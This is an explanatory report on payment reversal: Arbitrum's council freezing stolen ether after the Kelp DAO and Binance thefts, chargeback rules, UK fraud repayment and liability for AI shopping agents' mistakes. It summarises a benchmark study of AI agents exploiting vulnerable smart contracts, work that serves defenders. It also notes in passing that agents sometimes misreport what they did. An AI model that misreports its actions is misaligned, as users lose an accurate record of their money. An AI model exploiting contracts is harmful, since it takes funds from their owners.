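3. That transaction moved 30,765.67 ether to a holding address, where it would stay until Arbitrum's token holders approved its release.
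4. The original contract went back into place.

The last three steps formed a single operation, so the altered contract never stayed in use.

The report must be mistaken in dating the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already appeared at 12:26 a.m. Eastern time that day, and The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the date as 20 April. The error probably arose because it was already 21 April in Universal Time.

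The council therefore acted two to three days after the theft. In April, the members had to decide whether to act at all, which probably took longer than signing. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a software repair the previous October, when the council completed an emergency upgrade about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation asked for it. Ellis (2026), in *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Hack*, reports that nine of the 12 members voted for the freeze, and quotes one of them, Griff Green, on "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Law enforcement had given Arbitrum information about the exploiter's identity.

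The ether was worth about $71 million, or 24% of the amount stolen, and the council could not reach the rest. The Defiant, citing the investigator ZachXBT, reports that after the freeze the attackers began moving funds from Ethereum to Bitcoin, where no council can freeze funds.

### The dispute over the council's power

Most people who replied to the council's report approved of the result. One wrote that waiting for a full vote would have meant losing the money. Another saw the arrangement as a sensible compromise, because the council could freeze the ether quickly but could not decide alone who would get it.

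The same replies included serious objections. Robby Greenfield called the freeze the right decision but pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address that uses the same contracts, and that nothing in the software limits this power to stolen funds. Others asked what evidence the council needed, who could request a freeze and whether the authorities had asked for this one. They wanted the council to publish its rules before the next emergency, which might be less clear-cut.

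These objections are strong because the safeguard depends on the judgement of nine people. The council had published no criteria for moving someone's ether, so Arbitrum's users could not have predicted when it would do so. Useful criteria would be hard to write, because a narrow rule might exclude the next theft and a broad one would do little to reassure anyone who fears an unjustified freeze.

One reply suggested that a response within hours would show that the arrangement worked, while a response that took days would be a reason to reconsider the threshold for action or the monitoring. The April freeze was too slow by that standard. It recovered what it did because the attackers had left some of the ether on Arbitrum for more than two days.

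### Who gets the frozen money

Arbitrum's token holders planned to give the ether to DeFi United, a recovery effort led by Aave Labs and Kelp to compensate the users who lost money. Before the transfer, a different group of victims claimed the ether.

The lawyer Charlie Gerstein represents people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, told Arbitrum's token holders that a federal court in New York had authorised him to serve a restraining notice on them. He posted this in the forum thread where they were discussing the release. His firm served the notice on 1 May, arguing that the ether counted as North Korean property because investigators had publicly attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit.

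Aave asked Judge Margaret Garnett to lift the notice. According to The Defiant, if she kept it in place, Aave wanted the creditors to post a bond of at least $300 million, more than four times the value of the frozen ether, to cover any harm from the delay. The judge instead modified the notice so that the token holders could vote to move the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave, and nobody would be in contempt of court for taking part. In return, Aave agreed to be bound by the notice too, so the creditors kept their claim after the transfer, Zippfeed explains.

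The freeze had made this dispute possible. No creditor could collect the ether while the thieves held it, but once an identifiable organisation controlled it, a court could tell that organisation what to do with it. Stopping a transfer is therefore only the first stage of recovery. The people who stop it may then have to decide between rival claims or wait for a judge to do so.

### A faster response to a larger theft

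Six months later, the council used the same power again. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance said its initial investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, which let the attackers submit withdrawals. The theft was not a smart-contract exploit, but the stolen money was on blockchains, and the response shows how fast people with emergency powers can now act.

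Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million in USDT, the stablecoin it issues, 37 minutes after the main theft. Circle froze $823 million of its own stablecoin three minutes later. Going by the time given in 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), the Arbitrum council took about four hours to move 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the network's own token, to a holding address. It used the same method as in April, and may have acted faster this time because its members had a tested procedure and had already argued over the principle.

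| Case | Time until someone secured funds | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 33 days for the stolen ether | Most of the Ethereum network | Members got their ether back on the main chain |
| Parity, 2017 | Never | Most of the Ethereum network | About 514,000 ether still stuck |
| Kelp DAO, 2026 | Two to three days | Nine of 12 council members | 24% frozen, then subject to rival claims |
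| Binance, 2026 | 37 minutes to about four hours | Stablecoin issuers, or nine of 12 council members | About 44% frozen |

The last figure is an estimate by the analysis company Elliptic, cited in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). About 3% was frozen after the 2025 theft from another exchange, Bybit. Much of the improvement probably reflects which assets the thieves took. Bybit lost mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. The Binance thieves took a lot of stablecoins, and the issuers' freezes account for most of the 44%. The Arbitrum council froze about $30 million at 5 November prices, roughly 1% of everything frozen.

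Shortly after the theft, the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion in total. No company or council could freeze either currency, and the thieves could exchange other assets for them. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reported that Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the stolen assets into bitcoin by 7 November. An emergency power that covers only some assets gives thieves a reason to convert them into assets it doesn't cover.

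Freezing money also doesn't return it. Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the rightful owner, and has given back about $1.2 billion this way. According to Basis Desk, Circle's contract has no equivalent function. If an agent sent Circle's stablecoin to the wrong address, its user might persuade Circle to freeze the tokens and still have no direct way to recover them.

On Arbitrum, releasing frozen assets takes far longer than freezing them. On 5 November, Binance asked the token holders to return its assets and estimated that the process would take 49 days. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour, above the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. On 1 December, a judge in an Abu Dhabi court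 approved a six-week deadline for those holding stolen assets to hand them over, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). The recovered assets will stay separate while the parties dispute who owns them.

During the wait, ether fell from $2,249 on 5 November to $1,704 on 1 December, which cut the value of the 8,426 frozen ether by about $4.6 million. Binance might not have sold in that time, but it didn't have the option. A slow release is still better than a slow freeze, because the money stays frozen while people argue, and a longer process makes it harder for nine people to give it to a friend. If the freeze had also taken 49 days, the thieves would have had time to move everything.

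The people who use these powers also take on legal risk. In its proposal, Binance offered unlimited indemnity to the council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the company that develops the network. Few victims could afford such an offer, and council members may be less willing to help those who can't.

### How AI changes the timing

The cases so far concern the time between a theft and the response. Defenders also need time after a programmer publishes a flawed contract and before somebody exploits it. AI agents can shorten this period.

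In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how well agents could exploit contracts, in a project run by Anthropic and the research programme MATS. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, consists of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a copy of the blockchain as it was before the attack and has 60 minutes to write a program that takes money from the contract. The researchers tested only on simulated blockchains, so nobody lost real money.

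Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%. The simulated thefts were worth $550 million. But many of these attacks had been public for years, so the models' training data may have included accounts of them.

A fairer test used only contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts (56%), for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best models had exploited 2%, for about $5,000. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after 1 June 2025.

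The simulated takings on recent contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the year. This number deserves less weight than the success rate because two contracts supplied 92% of the value. A model that solved one of them would have appeared far more dangerous than a model that just missed it. The success rate is uncertain too, since with 34 contracts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Even 40% would be high enough to worry anyone responsible for a contract, and these models are now a year old.

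All the contracts in the benchmark had a known flaw, which makes the agent's job easier, so Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They chose these from 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain, keeping those that issued a standard token, had traded recently, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

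The whole scan cost $3,476 with GPT-5, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws, at a cost of $1,738 each, and the average profit after that cost was $109 per flaw. This was barely worth an attacker's effort, but costs were falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for each successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of a scan fell as much, an attacker would spend about $520 per flaw, and many contracts holding less money would become profitable targets. The saving might be smaller, because most of the scan's cost came from runs that found nothing.

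The researchers tried to warn the developers of the first flawed contract but got no reply. While they were working with a security group on a rescue, an anonymous volunteer recovered all the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw in that contract, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

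These results cover only one cause of losses. The researchers left out attacks that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, so a similar benchmark would probably have excluded the Binance theft. Better contract auditing would not have prevented that theft.

### Can defenders get there first?

Xiao and colleagues argue that developers can use the same agents to find flaws in their own contracts, and they released the benchmark partly for this purpose. The search costs developers less than attackers, who have to scan many contracts to find a flawed one. Each discovery cost $1,738 in the experiment, while a developer who already knows which contract to check could do so for about $1.22, or eight times for less than $10.

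This is the best reply to the argument that AI leaves too little time to intervene, because a flaw that the developer fixes before publishing the contract never requires intervention. But the three models missed 15 of the 34 recent contracts, so a check that finds nothing is weak evidence that a contract is safe, and an attacker may later try a better model. Checking before publication also does little for contracts that already hold money. Some cannot be updated, so their owners can only move the funds or hope that users will withdraw them.

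Developers who keep the ability to update or pause a contract can respond to a flaw found later, but users then have to trust whoever holds that power. L2BEAT, a tracking site cited in Basis Desk's November report, found that 79 of 83 networks built on Ethereum can change their software without giving users time to withdraw. A timelock would delay changes so that users could withdraw, but it would also have prevented Arbitrum's council from freezing the stolen ether immediately.

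Emergency powers therefore weaken the promise that a payment is final, even when nobody uses them. In 1974, banks as far away as London worried about New York's rarely used right to recall payments. A business that accepts ether on Arbitrum now has a similar reason to worry, although the council has so far used its power only against suspected thieves.

### When the agent makes the mistake

After an agent's mistaken transfer, as after a theft, the user usually can't take the money back and has very little time to find someone who can. The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes. Tether's response to the Binance theft, which involved a sum thousands of times as large, was among the fastest on record and took 37 minutes.

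In other ways an agent's mistake is easier to deal with. A thief plans an escape and chooses assets that nobody can freeze, whereas a mistaken payment may sit for days wherever the error sent it. The agent's software can also report every transfer as it happens, so the user can contact the recipient or the asset's issuer at once. The report should come from the wallet or the blockchain, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

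Recovery may be harder mainly because of the recipient. Taking ether back from a thief is easy to justify, but someone who received a mistaken payment may have shipped goods in return or reasonably believed it was a gift. Nine council members could hardly decide such cases from a blockchain record, and they would have no reason to meet about a $300 payment. Issuers might freeze a large sum if the police or a court asked them to, but for a small sum, the request would cost more than the money at stake.

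The most useful feature of these cases for agents is probably The DAO's delay. A one-hour cancel window would let a user who noticed a mistake in time stop the payment without help from a council, an issuer or the whole network. The seller would also know in advance when the payment became final, which is impossible when someone holds an unlimited emergency power.

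## Does a right of reversal cost more than it saves? Evidence from chargebacks

Card networks have let customers reverse payments through chargebacks for decades. Unlike Arbitrum's council, the networks follow published rules with fixed deadlines and handle small sums as well as large ones. Customers can also use chargebacks against sellers who did nothing wrong, so chargebacks are a good test of whether a right of reversal causes more loss than it prevents.

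### One disputed purchase

Suppose a customer in Ohio uses a Visa credit card to buy a $300 chair from an online shop. The chair never arrives, but the shop refuses a refund, saying the courier delivered it. The customer's bank, called the issuer, provided the card, and the shop's bank, called the acquirer, collects the shop's card payments. Visa sets the rules, carries messages between the two banks and decides the cases they can't settle.

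| Step | Usual time limit | Who has the $300 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer complains to the issuer | By law, 60 days after the first statement showing the charge; under Visa's rules, generally 120 days after the expected delivery | The shop |
| The issuer acknowledges the complaint and usually gives the customer a temporary credit | 30 days | The shop, while the issuer funds the credit |
| The issuer files a dispute, and the acquirer takes the $300 and a fee from the shop | Within Visa's 120 days | The issuer, which uses it to cover the credit |
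| The shop gives in or sends evidence through the acquirer | 30 days, less the time the acquirer needs | The acquirer, if the shop contests the dispute |
| The issuer drops the case or challenges the evidence, and the acquirer replies | 30 days each | The acquirer |
| The issuer asks Visa to arbitrate | About 10 days | Whichever side wins |

The shop's evidence might be a courier's photograph of the chair on the customer's porch. If the issuer finds this convincing, it withdraws the temporary credit and the customer owes $300 again. Few disputes over a chair would reach arbitration, because the loser pays fees of several hundred dollars.

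The issuer's legal deadline can pass before the network's dispute process ends. The issuer must give the customer a final answer within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days after receiving the complaint. But a dispute that both banks contest for as long as the rules allow can take 100 days to reach arbitration. Under the official commentary on the law, an issuer that has missed its deadline can't take the credit back, even if new evidence shows that the chair arrived. If Visa then rules for the shop, the issuer bears the loss.

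Shops that take cards accept a right of reversal that lasts about four months, far longer than the overnight recall that foreign banks objected to in 1974.

### The law and what the networks add

In the US, a credit card customer's right to dispute a charge comes from the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which regulators apply through Regulation Z. The act covers unauthorised charges, billing errors, and goods not delivered as agreed. The customer can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. Regulation Z also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

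The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E cover debit cards. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a reported error. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for most debit-card purchases, if it provisionally returns the money. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing is liable for at most $50, and one who takes longer may lose $500 or more. Regulation E offers no remedy for goods that never arrive, because the customer authorised the payment.

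The card networks' rules fill much of this gap. Cardholders usually pay nothing for fraudulent charges, and debit-card customers can also dispute missing or misdescribed goods. However, these rules are agreements between companies. Visa publishes them for its "financial institution clients". Cardholders can't file a case with Visa directly, and Visa tells them to take a disputed charge to their issuer.

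### Whether it is worth the cost

Chargebacks give sellers a reason to deliver what they promised. A shop that loses a dispute has to return the money and usually pays a fee, and one with too many disputes may lose the ability to take cards. Most customers never file a dispute, but they all benefit from this pressure and can buy from an unfamiliar shop without much risk.

The best evidence that a right of reversal creates value comes from a similar guarantee on eBay. In 2010, eBay began refunding buyers whose goods did not arrive or did not match the description, and recovering the money from the sellers. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) estimated that this raised total welfare, the combined gain to buyers and sellers, by 2.9%. Buyers had less need to rely on eBay's badge for its best sellers, because the guarantee protected them whichever seller they chose.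 The result may somewhat overstate the value of chargebacks, because eBay ran the marketplace and could see more of each dispute than a card issuer can.

The direct costs of chargebacks are small on average. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found in *Chargebacks* that US merchants faced about 1.6 chargebacks per 10,000 Visa and Mastercard transactions, worth around 6.5 cents per $100 of sales. Accepting a credit card costs an American merchant roughly $2 per $100, so chargebacks were a small part of that cost. These figures are a decade old, and the average includes in-person sales as well as online sales, where disputes are far more common.

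Sellers also bear much of the loss when a thief uses someone else's card. In a Federal Reserve survey of debit-card fraud in 2021, sellers bore nearly half the losses and issuers about a third. Sellers can shift online fraud losses to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, which has the issuer check the cardholder's identity during the purchase.

The most disputed cost is false claims by real buyers, such as a claim that a chair never came when it did. Suppose a shop earns $20 on each $100 sale and pays a $20 fee for each dispute. A successful false claim costs it $120, the profit on six sales. If five customers in 10,000 make such claims, the shop loses $600. It would recover that loss if the right to dispute brought in 30 more sales, an increase of 0.3%. A shop that earns only $2 per sale would need an increase of 3%. Chargebacks could therefore easily benefit the first shop and harm the second.

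Nobody knows how common false claims are. The issuer often can't tell a thief's purchase from one that the customer has forgotten or regrets, so official statistics do not separate them. Industry estimates are plentiful but come mostly from firms that sell ways to prevent or fight disputes. Mastercard, which owns such a business, published the widely quoted forecast of 324 million chargebacks worldwide in 2028. That forecast includes honest claims, so it doesn't measure abuse even if it is right.

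Card networks have made false claims harder to win. Since 2023, a merchant can defeat a fraud claim under Visa's rules by showing two earlier undisputed purchases on the same card, if details such as the device or internet address match.

On this evidence, a right of reversal is probably worth having in retail trade between strangers. Buyers gain confidence, sellers can usually spread the cost over many sales, and the seller is often the party best able to prevent the problem. When an agent makes the mistake, the seller is much less likely to be the party best able to prevent it.

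### Repaying victims in the UK without reversing the payment

Britain has tried a different remedy for bank transfers. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder with an unpaid invoice. The victim authorised the transfer, so the usual protection against unauthorised payments does not apply.

Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay most individual victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The victim's bank pays and recovers half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was complicit or grossly negligent, though vulnerable customers have more protection. The original transfer stays final, so the criminal keeps the money unless a bank freezes it, and the two banks bear the loss.

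In the rule's first three months, firms returned 86% of the money lost in cases it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023, when repayment was mostly voluntary, victims got back about two-thirds. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the rule excludes some cases, such as international transfers, but those exclusions alone are unlikely to explain an improvement of this size.

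UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a fifth fewer cases in 2024, although the rule guaranteeing repayment applied only to the last three months of that year. Cases fell by another 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, although banks had warned that the guarantee would make customers careless. The amount lost rose by 12% in that half-year, so the average loss per case also rose. Neither trend isolates the effect of the rule, because banks gained the power to delay payments in the month it took effect.

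The main advantage of this scheme is that it puts part of the cost on the bank that gave the criminal an account. That bank can look for suspicious patterns of incoming payments, which the victim can't do. Honest recipients also keep their money. For users of agents, the main drawback is that the rule covers only fraud. If an agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, the user has no claim under it. If a criminal deceives the agent rather than its user, a bank might argue that nobody deceived its customer.

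### Authorised, but not what the user wanted

An agent can spend a user's money with permission and still buy the wrong thing. In an example from the law firm FBT Gibbons, a consumer tells an agent to buy a replacement filter, and it buys the wrong one at twice the price. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority. The consumer gave the agent access to the account and told it to buy a filter, so the bank may well treat the payment as authorised.

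Under Regulation E's official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or colleague is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A court could treat an agent the same way. But software is not a person in law, and participants at a June 2026 meeting in London pointed out that no recognised legal framework exists for delegating payment authority to it. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records their example of a user who sets a £200 limit and an agent that finds the product for £202. The participants also expected lawsuits over agents that run up large bills while doing what their users asked.

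Credit-card customers have somewhat broader rights, but these may not help either. Regulation Z covers goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and the filter shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. A buyer in the EU would be better off, because consumers there can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. They may have to pay for the return, and the right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, which are among the purchases people most often suggest handing to agents.

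Reversing the payment for the filter would make the shop pay for an error it could not have detected. Reversals would also be expensive if agents made many such errors. If an agent bought the wrong thing once in 100 purchases and its users disputed a tenth of those mistakes, there would be 10 disputes per 10,000 purchases, about six times the average rate that Hayashi and colleagues found. Sellers might then refuse to deal with agents or charge them more.

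### Missing evidence

Card disputes depend on evidence that agents make harder to collect. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, published by TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, describes a user who allows an agent to make purchases "under $500 at travel merchants" and gets the wrong flight. The card was valid, the price was within the limit and the airline processed the booking correctly. To decide who was at fault, the issuer would need to know what the user asked for and why the agent chose that flight, but nobody in the dispute process currently has to record either.

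Existing fraud checks also work poorly for agents. As FBT Gibbons explains, 3-D Secure lets the issuer compare up to 150 details, including the device, its location and the rhythm of the customer's typing. An agent runs in a data centre and doesn't type, so the purchase looks suspicious. If the issuer then sends a one-time code to the customer's phone, the agent can't read it and the purchase fails. Visa's test of two matching earlier purchases may also fail, since an agent's internet address won't match the one the customer used when shopping without it.

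Even the type of transaction is unclear when an agent makes the purchase. Card networks divide payments into those that the customer starts and those that a merchant starts later under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. When an agent finds a new shop and buys something there a week after the user's request, the user is absent and has no earlier agreement with the shop. FBT Gibbons finds that this purchase fits neither category.

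Several companies have designed systems to record what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two signed documents: an intent mandate stating the user's conditions and a cart mandate recording the purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives the agent a payment token that works at only one merchant and for only one total. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent proves to the merchant both that the network has approved it and which customer it is acting for.

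These records should make the £202 purchase easy to settle, because anyone can compare two numbers, and the software should refuse the payment in the first place. The records help less with the flight, since the agent followed every condition the user had written down. A user could avoid such disputes by approving the exact flight before the agent pays, but that is an approval point, and users who must approve every purchase will benefit less from the agent. Participants in London worried that users would struggle to understand even the mandates they signed.

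### Who has agreed to pay

On 18 April 2026, Visa released rules specifically for purchases by agents, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). FBT Gibbons reports that they require identity checks under Visa's programme for agents and a special payment token in place of the card number. TinyFish adds that Visa requires payment instructions defined by the cardholder and a record of order confirmations kept for 120 days, the usual period for disputes. Mastercard runs a similar programme but, as of April, its public transaction rules did not mention agents.

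These rules help show that a real customer appointed the agent, but they are much less useful for deciding who pays when the agent makes a bad purchase. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* explains that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent authenticated properly, but that the industry has no separate liability rule for agents yet. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and is campaigning for terms that suit them.

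Visa's rules reportedly also include a clause making cardholders responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. This is uncertain, because FBT Gibbons does not mention the clause in its account of the same rules. If the clause exists, it could weaken a cardholder's case in disputes that depend only on network rules, such as one over a debit-card purchase that never arrived, but it could not remove statutory rights. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, for example, forbids agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it.

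American Express has gone furthest towards accepting the cost. In April 2026 it promised to protect customers from charges caused by the errors of AI agents registered with it. The terms appear in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*:

- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must have sent American Express a statement of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated.
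- The purchase must differ from that statement.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase to the seller, where this is possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. It may reject claims that nobody can verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of requests that are too subjective. A user who asked for a refundable hotel room and got a non-refundable one should have a good claim, but a user who asked for a nice room probably would not.

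American Express's promised protection was not yet in force in early May 2026. The company still described it as a future benefit and had not published the full terms or a list of registered agents. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reported in October that the company was introducing a framework to check a customer's intent before an agent pays. The protection depends on such a check, but introducing the check does not mean that American Express had begun to pay claims.

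Sellers keep their money under this arrangement, and American Express has a commercial reason to offer it. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026), Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, said that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more transactions to the network. The arrangement is financially plausible if agents rarely make mistakes. If one $100 purchase in 100 went wrong and customers could return half of the mistakes, covering the rest would cost about 50 cents per purchase. American Express charges merchants a little over $2 on a purchase of that size, although it spends much of that on rewards for cardholders. At an error rate of 5%, cover would cost about $2.50 per purchase, which is more than the whole fee.

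Other banks are keeping agents out. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November that JPMorgan Chase was blocking purchases by agents that had been given customers' card details. Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) reported that a coalition of international banks had warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Blocking agents is crude, but a bank has a reasonable case for it if it can't tell an agent from a thief.

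### The EU proposal

Legislators have also started to consider agents. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the subjects the act covers. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the act would apply 12 months after it enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some breaches.

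The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is unlikely to settle who pays for an agent's honest mistake. It would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices, and its main subjects are manipulative design, influencer marketing, personalisation, addictive design, pricing and contract fairness. Such rules are well suited to a shop that manipulates customers or a provider whose agent favours its own products, but less suited to an agent that misunderstood what the user wanted. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that existing EU rules also give little guidance on how to divide the loss from such a mistake among the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller.

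### Payments with no right to dispute

An agent that pays in stablecoins loses almost all of this protection, since x402 refunds are up to the seller. FBT Gibbons calls the choice of payment system a threshold question because it determines whether any of the dispute rules apply.

| What went wrong | Ordinary US credit-card dispute | American Express's planned cover | Direct x402 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
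| A thief used the account | Covered | Not designed for this | No right to a refund through the system |
| The seller never delivered | Covered | Not designed for this | Seller's choice, or a lawsuit |
| The agent spent $202 against a limit of $200 | Unclear | Covered, if the limit was in the authenticated request | Seller's choice |
| The agent met every stated condition but chose badly | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Seller's choice |

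The last row is the least encouraging, because an American cardholder whose agent makes a bad choice within the user's instructions may be no better off than someone who paid in stablecoins. Cards clearly help when the seller is at fault or a thief is involved, but agents did not introduce those risks.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, as they did after the Binance theft, but FBT Gibbons notes that most act only on a request from a court or the authorities. A user with a $40 complaint has no deadline, no standard of evidence and nobody obliged to reply. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, sets rules for issuers' reserves and for redeeming tokens but gives consumers no equivalent of a chargeback.

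Nakamoto argues that disputes make very small payments impractical. This holds for a weather report that costs a tenth of a cent, since a single $20 dispute fee would equal the revenue from 20,000 sales, but the argument is much weaker for a $300 chair from an unknown shop.

### What a reversal needs

Chargebacks work because the network can identify the seller. Every shop that takes cards has a contract with an acquirer, which has checked who runs the shop and can take money from its account. The person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens was known only by a name on X and a Solana address. Making agents' payments reversible requires either escrow or some limits on which addresses an agent can pay.

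The issuer also needs evidence of what the user asked for, recorded before the purchase. A user's later account is unreliable because a buyer who regrets a purchase has a reason to remember the request differently. An agent's account may be wrong too. A signed request with a price limit, a date and a list of required features would settle many disputes and protect sellers against false claims.

Finally, somebody has to be able to pay for a reversal. If a shop goes bankrupt after taking a payment, the acquirer usually has to cover the chargeback, so acquirers often hold back part of risky merchants' income. Nobody yet has a similar duty to cover the mistakes of most agents. The agent's provider may be a small company with little money, and its terms may limit what it owes. The user's issuer can refuse the claim, and the seller can fairly say that it delivered what the agent ordered. Unless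 a card company, an insurer or the provider has promised in advance to cover such errors, the user will probably bear the loss even though the payment system allows reversals.
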